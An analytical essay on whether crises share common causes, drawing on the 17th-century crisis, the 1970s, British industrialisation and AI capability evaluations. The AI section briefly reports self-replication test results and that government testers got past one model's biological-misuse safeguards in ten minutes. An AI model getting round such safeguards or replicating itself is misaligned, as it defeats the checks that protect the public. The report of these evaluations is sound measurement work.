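| Average number of challenges a year | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Years with no challenge | 43% | 60% |
| Years in which two particular challenges both strike | 1% | 3.25% |
| Years with four or more challenges | 0.5% | 7.4% |

A world with surges is calmer most of the time. It has about a one-in-five chance of going twenty years without four or more challenges in any single year, so two quiet decades are weak evidence against a common driver.

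In this example, the surges account for half of each challenge's risk, five percentage points out of ten, so beta is about 0.5. The simplest version of the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component, so with the same beta all eight challenges would arrive at once in about 5% of years. In the surge example, all eight strike together less than once in a thousand years. Knowing the size of the shared risk is therefore of limited use without also knowing how many challenges a shared cause usually sets off. The IAEA's guide recommends more flexible models partly for this reason.

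It is also easy to mistake a coincidence for a common driver. If there are thirty possible crises instead of eight, each with an independent 10% chance, four or more strike in about 35% of years. Anyone who calculates the odds of those particular four after they happen will always find them surprisingly low. Anyone who wants to know whether AI is driving a cluster should choose the list of challenges before the cluster appears.

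### The seventeenth century

Many people in the 1640s thought so many disasters could not be a coincidence. In 1648 a Swedish diplomat, Johann Adler Salvius, marvelled at revolts from France to the Ottoman Empire and wondered whether the stars could explain them. Others blamed a comet that appeared in 1618.

Parker, in *Crisis and Catastrophe*, proposes a better candidate, the climate. He lists 49 major revolts and revolutions worldwide between 1635 and 1666. The Ming dynasty fell in China, Portugal and Catalonia rebelled against Spain, and the English beheaded their king. Over the same years, northern China had its driest year in five centuries, in 1640, and the Northern Hemisphere had its third-coldest summer in six centuries, in 1641. Twelve large volcanoes erupted around the Pacific between 1638 and 1644, releasing sulphur dioxide that reflected sunlight. From 1645 sunspots almost disappeared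 for seventy years, a sign of a weaker sun. Cold and drought ruined harvests in places where the population had already outgrown its food supply. In Madrid in 1647, after rain made the roads impassable, the city used up almost all its flour, and a minister warned the king to expect violence.

Revolts cannot change the weather, so if bad weather and revolts go together, either the weather causes the revolts or something else drives both. But severe cold did not always lead to revolt. In his London Review of Books review of *Global Crisis*, Parker's later book on the subject, David Parrott points out that the winter of 1695 was the worst in five hundred years and that January 1709 was colder still. In France, hunger, cold and disease killed more than a million people between 1691 and 1701 and another 600,000 in the winter of 1708–9, but the French did not rise up as they had in the 1640s. Japan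 and the north Italian states came through the cold of the mid-17th century relatively well because their rulers kept out of expensive wars. Parrott concludes that the damage would have been considerably smaller without war, heavy taxes and inept government. Parker also attributes the disaster to the combination of cold and vulnerable societies.

Another review of the book, Degroot's *Global Crisis* (2014), questions whether the cold came everywhere at once. Much of the Northern Hemisphere cooled sharply in the late sixteenth century and warmed slightly in the 1630s, colonists on Chesapeake Bay probably had mild weather for most of the century, and the Dutch Republic had its golden age. If the cold did not come everywhere at once, it cannot explain why the revolts happened at the same time. This objection is stronger against a century of steady cooling than against the freezing summers of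 1641 to 1643, which Parker documents well. But those summers came too late to explain some of the revolts. Scotland rebelled in 1637, and the number of major uprisings in China had already passed seventy in the 1620s.

Parker also mentions earlier cold spells, along with later ones. There are nine between 1619 and 1675, and they cover about a third of the years in that period, or nearly half if a revolt may follow a year later. Many revolts would fall near a cold spell by luck. The list of 49 also includes both Portugal's revolt against Spain and the revolts of Portuguese colonists in Brazil, Africa and Asia a few months later, which were really one revolt spreading. The size of the disaster is in dispute too. *Are Climate Change and Crisis Synonymous* argues that Europe's population stagnated and certainly did not fall by a third. (Parker's firmest figures are regional, such as a loss of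 20–45% in Germany during the Thirty Years' War.)

Climate probably raised the odds of revolt in many places at once. That makes it a common cause, but its effects depended heavily on what governments were already doing.

### The 1970s

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut supplies during a war with Israel, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. The price more than doubled after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Rich countries suffered high inflation and high unemployment together, a combination known as stagflation.

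The usual account of the 1970s is that expensive oil raised prices and cut output, so one crisis caused the next without a common driver. In 2001 the economists Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian argued instead that loose monetary policy came first, feeding inflation and pushing up demand for oil. If they are right, expensive oil and inflation had a common cause.

Comparing countries helps, since they all faced the same world oil price. Inflation peaked at about 7% in West Germany, where the central bank kept money tight, and at about 24% in Britain, so oil alone did not determine how much inflation a country had. West Germany still had a recession in 1975, which suggests that oil contributed more to the slump than to the inflation. American inflation had reached nearly 6% in 1970, three years before the embargo, so some of it would have come without the embargo. Neither oil nor easy money explains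 the whole cluster of crises. Easy money did not start the war of 1973 or bring down the Shah of Iran, and the timing of those two events was partly bad luck for countries that had come to depend on imported oil.

### 2020 to 2022

A pandemic, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a run of extreme weather, including disastrous floods in Pakistan, all happened within three years. Without the pandemic, there would have been a good deal less inflation afterward, but the floods would still have happened, and probably the war too, since Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014.

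Climate change may be a weak, more distant common cause. Homer-Dixon, in *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, notes that it worsens extreme weather and also drives wild animals closer to people, making it easier for new diseases to jump to humans. But it acts over decades, so it can hardly explain why a pandemic began in one particular year.

Crises with separate origins can still make each other worse. *Understanding polycrisis* (Mark, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes the desert locusts that began to swarm in July 2019, months before anyone had heard of COVID-19, and attacked crops in 23 countries. Kenya had its worst invasion in 70 years. The pandemic then disrupted supplies of pesticide and spraying equipment and drew the world's attention away from the locusts, while lockdowns interrupted trade in food. The locusts and the virus arrived together by coincidence, but farmers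 in Kenya experienced them as a single disaster. Whether crises share a cause matters most to people trying to predict or prevent the next cluster.

### Counting shocks

Finding out whether crises overlap more than they used to requires a count that includes the uneventful years, not just three well-known clusters. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *The dynamics of polycrisis* summarises one such count, which Louis Delannoy and colleagues published in 2025. They used records from 175 countries between 1970 and 2019 and sorted sudden shocks into six kinds: climatic (such as floods), geophysical, ecological, economic (such as currency crises), technological and conflict.

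For each country and year, they listed the types of shock that occurred and counted every pair, so a country with a flood, a currency crisis and a terrorist attack in the same year added three pairs. They then compared the total with a theoretical maximum in which every country suffers every type of shock every year.

The co-occurrence of crises rose worldwide from 1970 to 2000. It rose fastest in Asia, where it reached nearly 1.75% of the maximum, while in other regions it peaked at between 0.5% and 1%. After 2000 it levelled off in the Middle East and Africa and declined elsewhere. Delannoy and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern fits poorly with the view that crises have become steadily more entangled.

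Two shocks co-occur in this sense if they hit the same country in the same year, and Delannoy and colleagues warn that this does not show that one caused the other or that the two are otherwise related. They also did not compare the number of pairs with the number expected by chance. If two types of shock each hit a tenth of countries at random, 1% of countries will suffer both. If each becomes twice as common, 4% will suffer both, although the two are still unrelated. The rise to 2000 could therefore reflect more shocks, or merely better records of them, without any closer connection. Terrorist attacks appear in all three of the most common pairs of shock types, but they are also by far the most frequently recorded shock. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary goes too far when it calls climate, technology and conflict shocks "far more likely to strike together", because a count of pairs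 cannot show that.

The decline is uncertain as well. Delannoy and colleagues think more systematic reporting after 2000 explains the change in trend. Their data on failures of crops, livestock and fisheries stop in 2013, which lowers the count in the study's last years. They also left out political crises and migration. They gave a small flood the same weight as a catastrophic one because records of deaths and losses were too inconsistent to use. The study ends just before the pandemic.

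### "Just history happening"

The historian Niall Ferguson has dismissed the polycrisis as "just history happening". On this view, bad things have always happened at the same time, and forces such as market prices usually keep them from getting out of hand. Parrott reports a similar joke, that what is called "history" in other centuries is called "crisis" in the seventeenth. Mark and colleagues describe a related criticism, that people tend to see connections between weakly linked crises. The calculation with thirty crises supports these sceptics, since a world with many independent risks will have a cluster every few years.

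Homer-Dixon replies that the world has changed too much for past experience to be reassuring. Human energy use has grown sixfold since 1950. The Earth now absorbs more energy from the sun than it gives off, by at least 0.9 watts per square metre. The population has quadrupled in about a century, and people, goods and information move around the world far more than before. Air freight, for example, grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020. Cholera took years to circle the globe in the nineteenth century and influenza took months in 1918, but a new virus can now do it in weeks.

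These figures show that conditions are new, but they don't measure whether crises coincide more often than chance would allow, which is the point of Ferguson's objection. Homer-Dixon's argument is stronger on what happens after a crisis begins. Ferguson could accept that diseases now spread faster and still deny that more crises begin together. Air travel, container shipping and the internet all kept growing after 2000, so if connections alone made shocks coincide, Delannoy and colleagues should have found more overlap in those years. They found less in most regions, though a count that ignores severity would not show whether the overlapping shocks had become more destructive.

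## Did the challenges of industrialization arrive together?

Britain between about 1780 and 1880 is the closest historical case of many challenges with a common technological cause. Machines for spinning and weaving cloth, new ways of making iron and, later, steam power moved work from cottages into mills and people from villages into towns. During that century Britain faced stagnant wages, children working in factories, rioters who wrecked machines, demands for the vote, the cost of poor relief and very high death rates in the cities.

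### Engels' pause

Allen (2009) uses the term *Engels' pause* for the decades when output per worker grew and wages hardly did. The name refers to Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while the average real wage (what wages could buy) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

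Allen explains both periods with a single model. New inventions were of little use without capital, such as mills, machines and houses for the workers who moved to town, and employers could seldom make up for a lack of capital by hiring more people. Capital was scarce, and the return on it rose from about 10% a year to over 20%. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for new capital had to come from profits and rents, and income shifted towards owners while the economy adopted the inventions. By the middle of the century Britain had enough capital to match its technology, and wages began to rise with output. When Allen removed population growth from the simulation, wages no longer stagnated, because Britain did not have to equip so many new workers. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, inequality did not rise, but the economy did not grow either.

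Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer estimates of national output and found a smaller gap. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 44% and the buying power of earnings by 27%. Much of the remaining gap came from prices. Workers spent most of their money on food and rent, while cotton cloth, which Britain made in growing amounts, was getting cheaper. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages rose by 40%, almost as much as output per worker. By his estimate, workers' share of national income stayed between 56% and 65%, whereas Allen estimates that it fell from about 60% to about half. The share going to profits grew, but at the expense of landowners. Two other sets of estimates put the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 at 35% and 47%, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

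Some economists who worry about AI treat the pause as a warning. Crafts considers it a poor precedent, because the main problem was slow growth, not fast growth that enriched only a few. But he and Allen agree that workers waited a long time for real wages to rise substantially. Even by Crafts's figures, workers' earnings bought only 14% more in 1830 than in 1770. He adds that the population was growing so fast that, under earlier conditions, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820.

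### Weavers, rioters and Chartists

Averages obscure what happened to workers who lost their trades to machines. Mechanical spinning at first made handloom weavers prosperous, because there was more yarn to weave. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, and their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. As power looms spread, pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 handloom weavers remained by 1850.

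Workers attacked machines in two main waves. From 1811 to 1816 the Luddites smashed knitting frames in Nottinghamshire, and then cloth-finishing machines and power looms further north. Parliament responded in 1812 by making frame-breaking punishable by death. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work, and the courts hanged some of them and transported hundreds to Australia. The state did far less about the loss of work. In 1841 a royal commission advised the handloom weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

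Other workers wanted the vote, which the Reform Act of 1832 had given to only about a fifth of men, all of them property-holders. The Chartists, named after the People's Charter of 1838, demanded votes for all men and a secret ballot, among other reforms. Parliament rejected their petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, although more than three million people had signed the second. Reforms between 1867 and 1884 quadrupled the male electorate and introduced the secret ballot.

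### Poor relief

Since the reign of Elizabeth I, each English parish had taxed property to support the poor. The historian Szreter, in *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain*, credits this system with helping to make England the first country where people stopped dying of famine. He thinks it also helped industry grow, because people who could count on support wherever they moved were more willing to leave the land for work in towns.

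Bad harvests and wartime prices pushed up the cost of poor relief in the 1790s, and by the early nineteenth century it took about 2% of national income, the most generous level in Europe. In 1834 Parliament rewrote the Poor Law, and spending fell by half. People without work now had to enter workhouses to get relief, and the workhouses separated husbands from wives. Some northern parishes refused to build them, since mill workers usually lost their jobs because of bad trade rather than idleness. The reform removed much of a working safety net just as slumps began to leave whole towns short of work for months at a time.

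### Children in the mills

Parliament limited the hours of apprentices in cotton mills in 1802, but this law and the next few did little because nobody had the job of enforcing them. The Factory Act of 1833 covered woollen as well as cotton mills. It barred children under nine, limited those aged nine to thirteen to 48 hours a week, and required two hours of schooling a day. It also created four inspectors with the power to impose penalties. According to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, there were about 4,000 mills, and owners widely evaded the law. Each inspector had about a thousand mills to cover, which would have taken more than a year at three visits every working day.

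The number of children in textile factories nevertheless fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the following years, according to a university wiki article, *Factory Acts*. One suggested reason is that owners had to arrange the schooling, which made child workers more expensive. The law may therefore have worked partly by raising costs, with little help from the inspectors. Its reach grew slowly. According to the National Archives' *1833 Factory Act*, women and young people in textile mills got a ten-hour day in 1847, the rules extended beyond textiles in 1867, and the minimum working age became twelve in 1901.

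### Deaths in the towns

In Liverpool between 1838 and 1844, about three in ten children who reached their first birthday died before their fifth. Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in towns of more than 100,000 people averaged 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, compared with about 41 for England as a whole. Cholera terrified people when it reached Britain in 1831 and returned in 1848, 1854 and 1866, but familiar infections killed far more.

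Szreter argues in *Health and Wealth* that such suffering is a normal result of rapid growth. He divides the process into disruption, deprivation, disease and death. Growth breaks up old arrangements, as migrants leave their relatives behind and skills lose their value. Many people then lose their income or any claim to help from others. They crowd into places without clean water or drains, fall ill and die in large numbers, unless political action prevents it.

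Szreter blames the wrong kind of democratic reform for about half a century of political inaction in Britain. A law of 1835 gave control of town councils to shopkeepers and other small property-owners, who paid the local taxes and voted against spending them. Towns also had little legal power to borrow, so some sold their water supply to private companies, hoping the companies would improve it. The Public Health Act of 1848, inspired by the civil servant Edwin Chadwick, was meant to push towns into building sewers and waterworks at their own taxpayers' expense. Most towns refused, and residents who could afford it moved to the suburbs. By 1854 a campaign against central interference had driven Chadwick from office.

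The stalemate broke after 1869, when Parliament gave many more people a vote in town elections. In Birmingham the screw manufacturer Joseph Chamberlain appealed to working men who could vote but paid no local property tax. Large employers supported him because they wanted healthier workers, and small property owners had to pay their share. Councils across the country began to borrow for sanitary works. *Sanitary Investment and the Decline of Urban Mortality in England and Wales* (Harris and Hinde, 2018) cites loans of £11 million between 1858 and 1870 and £84 million between 1871 and 1897. Average borrowing rose from under £1 million a year to more than £3 million, although some of the money went to projects unrelated to health. Life expectancy in England and Wales rose from about 41 years in the early 1840s to about 53 shortly before the First World War, even though the urban share of the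 population had more than doubled since 1801.

It is hard to establish how much of the improvement came from sewers and water, because towns with the worst health had the most reason to invest. Chapman (2017), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861–1900*, compared changes within towns and found that investment explained at least 22% to 25% of the fall in urban death rates. He then used each town's investment in the previous decade to predict its current investment, to rule out spending prompted by a sudden rise in deaths, and the share rose to between 54% and 60%. This method assumes that earlier investment affected deaths only through later investment, which would be wrong if towns that borrowed early also did other useful things, such as hiring good medical officers. As a check, Chapman tested whether investment was linked to deaths from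 violence and childbirth, which sewers should not affect, and found no link. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2023), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, point out that public health spending is difficult to measure and that few death records cover towns alone. The lower estimate is safer, and it is still a large effect.

Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, disputes the claim that industrial towns became much deadlier after 1830. Szreter and Mooney's estimate for the 1830s rests on Glasgow's burial records alone, and their estimate for the 1840s on Liverpool and Manchester. Davenport found that deaths among children aged one to four rose in all kinds of places, including remote villages. In the Devon parish of Morchard Bishop, 48 in every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday between 1825 and 1837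 died before their fifth. In the surrounding district, the figure was 86 between 1838 and 1844. Some of that increase may reflect the larger area, but child deaths also rose in Sweden, which had barely begun to industrialise. The most likely cause is a more virulent strain of scarlet fever, and the higher death rates lasted until about 1870. Szreter and Mooney reject this account, and Davenport replied to them in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*.

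If Davenport is right, industry did not cause much of the rise in deaths, although towns were still far more dangerous than the countryside. Towns had been much more dangerous before industrialisation. By 1850 babies in Liverpool and Manchester died at no higher a rate than babies in small market towns had a century earlier. Szreter's claim that growth always threatens health also needs qualifying. *Industrialization and Health in Historical Perspective* uses the heights of military recruits to compare health in eight countries. Health improved throughout industrialisation in Sweden and worsened most clearly where towns grew fast, as in England, Australia and Japan.

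### One at a time, or all at once?

The dates below are approximate, and some are matters of judgement, especially the dates when a problem became acute or a remedy had worked.

| Challenge | Became acute | State first acted | Action became effective | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in mills | 1790s | 1802, without inspectors | 1833 in textiles, in part; 1867 in other industries | 40 to 75 |
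| Poor relief | 1795 | 1834, by cutting it | 1911, with national insurance | 115 |
| Stagnant wages | 1800 | 1846, indirectly, by allowing cheaper grain imports | Wages were already rising by the 1840s | 40 |
| Machine-breaking | 1811 | 1812, with the death penalty | Riots over by 1832; little help for weavers | 20 |
| Deaths in towns | 1830s | 1848 | 1870s | 40 |
| Exclusion from the vote | 1838 | 1867 | 1884 for most men | 45 |

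The six challenges arrived one after another, becoming acute over about 45 years, or roughly one every nine years. They overlapped because Britain settled them slowly. If a new problem appears every nine years and takes forty to settle, four or five will be unsettled at any time. In 1842 at least four were unsettled: child labour, poor relief, deaths in towns and the vote. A slump left mill towns without work that year, and strikers shut factories across northern England. The Chartists also presented their largest petition, Chadwick published a report on labourers' squalid living conditions, and Parliament banned women and young boys from working underground in mines.

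Between 1832 and 1836 Parliament reformed its own elections, regulated factories, rewrote the poor law, reorganised town government and created a national register of births and deaths. The long delays came after the laws were passed, when four inspectors had to police thousands of mills, or when town councils declined to build sewers.

The laws also affected one another, and politics more widely, in ways that the machines did not directly cause. Szreter argues that the cuts of 1834 drove the urban poor to depend on their own chapels and clubs, which left towns so divided that few people trusted a council with a large budget. That helped to defeat the Public Health Act of 1848. The cuts also had the more useful effect of leading Chadwick, who had helped to design them, to take up sanitation. He was dismayed when relief costs kept rising in many places, and concluded that sickness was making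 people poor. Anger at the workhouses won recruits for Chartism.

### How far was there one driver?

The usual test for a common cause is to ask which problems would have occurred without it. Without mechanised industry, children would not have tended spinning machines and the weaving trade would not have collapsed. The cost of poor relief would probably have risen anyway, since it rose steeply in the rural south, where there were few factories but bread was expensive. Cholera came from Asia and would have reached Britain's ports in any case, though crowded towns with dirty water helped it spread.

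War explains much of the timing. Britain fought France almost continuously from 1793 to 1815, and the Luddites began smashing textile machines when the war had closed export markets and poor harvests had made food expensive. Allen regards the war, the harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846, as incidental because his model reproduces the long trend in wages without them. That is a reasonable argument about the trend, but it doesn't show that these events had little effect on when unrest broke out. For much of the period, national output estimates exist for only a handful of years, and Allen interpolated between them, which smooths out any bad year.

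Population growth is a stronger candidate for a second driver. The population grew by about 0.4% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.1% a year between 1770 and 1820. In Allen's simulations, wages stagnate only when fast population growth and fast invention occur together, so their effects multiply. Wages rose after 1860 even though the population grew just as fast, because Britain had by then built up enough capital.

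The technology also spread slowly. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, and at that rate it would take about 175 years to double. Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to that growth between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt patented his engine. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13% of workers. Industrialisation was the most important single cause of the cluster, but it worked through a growing population, a long war and a series of badly designed laws. The challenges arrived one after another partly because the machines spread one industry at a time.

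### How the state caught up

Industrial growth first weakened the state's knowledge of its own population. The Church of England had recorded baptisms, marriages and burials since 1538, but it could not keep up with the crowds moving into the towns, many of whom belonged to other churches. By the early nineteenth century, neither the government nor local officials knew who many townspeople were. The new industrial wealth helped to fix this. Prosperous Protestants outside the Church of England campaigned for equal rights in the northern and midland cities, and in 1836 Parliament gave them a civil register, with paid registrars across England and Wales.

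Within a few years officials could rank towns by their death rates. A review of the *First and Second Reports of the Commissioners for Enquiring into the State of Large Towns and Populous Districts*, published in the 1840s, gives figures quoted by a Dr Duncan, in which about one person in 29 died each year in Liverpool, compared with one in 37 in London. Liverpool was among the few places that acted quickly. According to *History Matters*, it obtained its own Act of Parliament in 1846, and at the start of 1847 William Henry Duncan took office there as Britain's first medical officer of health, alongside an engineer and an inspector of nuisances.

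Most towns had the same information and did nothing with it for another quarter of a century. The General Register Office, which ran the civil register, publicised the death rates so energetically that, in Szreter's view, the middle and upper classes knew how unhealthy their towns were. He calls such information necessary but not sufficient, and the towns lacked a majority willing to pay.

The government also appointed inspectors in stages, starting with the four for factories in 1833 and adding inspectors of prisons in 1835, schools in 1839 and mines in 1843. These small staffs could report abuses long before they could stop them. A professional civil service took longer to develop. An official report in 1854 recommended choosing civil servants by examination instead of patronage, but most departments opened their posts to competition only in 1870. Medical officers and sanitary inspectors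 became established professions in the later decades of the century, once councils had the money to employ them.

Railways and the telegraph helped the government sooner, though mainly to keep order. In 1842 it sent troops by train to the northern strikes, twelve years after the first major passenger line between cities opened from Liverpool to Manchester. In April 1848 it took control of the telegraph network for several days around a mass Chartist meeting in London. The telegraph also gave officials less time to decide, as diplomats found in 1914. Sewers and clean water, which needed consent and money more than speed, came much later.

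By then manufacturers were helping in other ways. Chamberlain's generation had inherited secure fortunes and could think beyond the next year's profits, whereas their fathers and grandfathers had resented every local tax. Chamberlain had Birmingham borrow to take over local monopolies, such as power and transport, and spend the profits on city services. Birmingham and Glasgow competed to outdo each other, and smaller towns such as Halifax and Doncaster followed. By 1890, over fifty years after registrars began recording deaths, local authorities accounted for more than 41% of all public spending in Britain and spent much of their money on water and sewers.

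## Would AI-driven challenges be more correlated than earlier ones?

The challenges of industrial Britain became acute one after another over about 45 years, partly because a machine that spun cotton could not weave it or thresh corn. A single AI model can write software, answer questions about viruses and search a bank's computers for flaws. People who expect AI-driven challenges to arrive together mostly reason from this difference. Their argument runs as follows:

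1. Capability in different fields rises together, because the same models serve all of them.
2. Each challenge becomes live, meaning that somebody has to make a consequential decision about it, when AI reaches a certain level of capability.
3. Those levels lie close together compared with the pace of progress.
4. So the challenges arrive together.

Whether two levels of AI capability count as close depends on how fast AI moves from one to the other. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human expert. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that, for software tasks, this length has doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024.

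As an invented example, suppose one challenge arises when AI can do ten-hour tasks and another when it can do thousand-hour tasks. The length of task AI can do has to double six to seven times between the two. If each doubling takes seven months, the challenges arrive nearly four years apart. If it takes four months, the gap is a little over two years, and if it takes one month, the gap is less than seven months.

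Many challenges also need something besides AI that takes time to prepare, such as a laboratory or a factory. If the first challenge needs half a year of physical preparation and the second needs three years, the difference adds two and a half years to the gap between them, however fast AI capabilities improve. Faster progress shortens only the part of the gap that comes from waiting for AI to become more capable. In a very fast transition, physical preparation would account for most of the gap, unless AI sped up that work too.

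### Do capabilities rise together?

Epoch AI, a research group that collects test results for AI models, has the broadest evidence. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 39 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model, which predicts results on the individual tests well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal-component analysis to find out what a single score misses. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then the next-best sum unrelated to the first, and so on. If coding skill were unrelated to science skill, no single sum would account for much of the variation.

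The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The main component captured about half of the variance, and tests as different as graduate science questions and programming had similar positive weights in it. A second component was barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models scored highly on it if they were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which probably makes the data look somewhat more one-dimensional than they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the index and acknowledges that one model may beat another at coding but lose to it at understanding images.

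Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Models' skills in separate fields are therefore almost as closely correlated as their skills within one field.

Some of this agreement arises because models have improved over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, so any two tests covering models from across those years will rank them similarly. That would be a serious problem for a study of whether AI has one general ability, but it matters less here, because challenges would arrive together if capabilities rose in the same years for any reason.

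The correlation between AI models' abilities may be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared scores on four benchmarks across successive generations of models. One component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64% among models released from September 2024, when developers began to train them to reason at length before answering. The later group has only four models, though, and the best models now score so close to the maximum on some of these tests that the differences between them mean little.

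Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a developer can't raise one skill without raising the rest. In the "contingent" world, skills are separate and rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each. Claude's weakness at advanced mathematics, after Anthropic had concentrated on coding, was slight evidence for the contingent world, and so is the money that developers spend on specialised training data. In a contingent world, a company could choose to improve a model's drug design without improving its hacking, which would be impossible in a deep world. In either world, a skill that lags can catch up quickly. About a year after Epoch AI's analysis, an internal Claude model was producing new results in theoretical computer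 science.

METR's 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, which relied mostly on published scores, found larger gaps. Models could handle tasks of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, science questions and competition mathematics, and these lengths were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer from its screen or click through websites, they could manage only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter. Those lengths were growing about as fast, which put computer use around two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software doubled its score about every 20 months. At those rates, five years would bring 15 doublings in a field that doubles every four months and three in driving, so the gap would widen greatly even though both were improving. METR treats each benchmark as noisy. Models scored poorly on computer use partly because they had trouble controlling the mouse, and the comparison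 doesn't cover work like nursing or management.

### What the UK's tests show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, with the fields most relevant to security in mind. In most of its tests each model attempts each task ten times. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains these results:

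| Field | What AISI tested | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Biology | Open-ended questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below the experts in 2022 | 60% above them in 2025 |
| Autonomy | Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
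| Self-replication | 11 simplified steps towards a model copying itself | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% in summer 2025 |

All four rose steeply over the same two or three years, which is good evidence that capabilities rise together, but they reached expert level at different times. Models beat biology PhDs on written questions at the start of 2024, but none completed a hacking task that needs ten years' experience until 2025. The dates varied even within biology. Models passed experts at fixing failed experiments in mid-2024, wrote their first workable laboratory protocols late that year, and passed experts at diagnosing problems from photographs in mid-2025. At the end of the period, they still could not carry out the whole design of a plasmid, a ring of DNA that genetic engineers use.

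AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later estimated that, as of February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's previous estimate was eight months. METR's results for software imply 4.2 months over a similar period. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because hacking consists largely of programming, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes cybersecurity tasks in its own suite. Two models released in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded AISI's trend. AISI cannot tell by how much, because the models solved nearly all of its six longest tasks.

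### Does each challenge have a level?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability levels separately for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached this level, making it the first model the company had rated Critical. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

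Such a capability level is less fixed than a written definition suggests. An attacker needs more capability against a better-defended target, so a hospital that repairs its software raises the level at which hacking becomes a crisis for it. The level also depends on who has the model. AISI found that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best proprietary ones by four to eight months, so a challenge that arises only when criminals have a capability would come later than one that arises as soon as a government has it. Safeguards matter too. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The strength of safeguards depended mostly on the company's effort and hardly at all on the model's capability.

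A few challenges don't begin at a clear level of AI ability. Job losses build up as firms slowly adopt AI. Disputes over the moral status of AI systems may depend more on how people feel about the systems than on what they can do, and over a third of people in Britain have already used AI for emotional support or company. The argument for correlated arrival is strongest for weapons and hacking, where an ability either exists or doesn't, and weakest for social questions.

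### Laboratories, factories and rockets

The claim that the levels lie close together has the least evidence. Most tests are done on a computer. These tests resemble real hacking, but in biology much of the difficulty comes after the computer work.

AISI found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with the best AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on a series of tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people without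 AI (6.6%) and four of the 77 with it (5.2%) completed the core steps.

People who used AI got further through most procedures and did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, although that difference could be chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect, and the models are now more than a year old. AISI also reports that in its own unpublished studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Still, the novices who used AI in the trial finished no more often than the others, even though models had outscored biology PhDs on written tests more than a year earlier.

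Events so far fit this gap. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the head of MI5 said in October 2026 that the biological outcome he feared had not yet happened. Anthropic had flagged five cases, between December 2025 and August 2026, of people using Claude for biological work that could be applied to weapons, though it did not claim that any of them meant harm.

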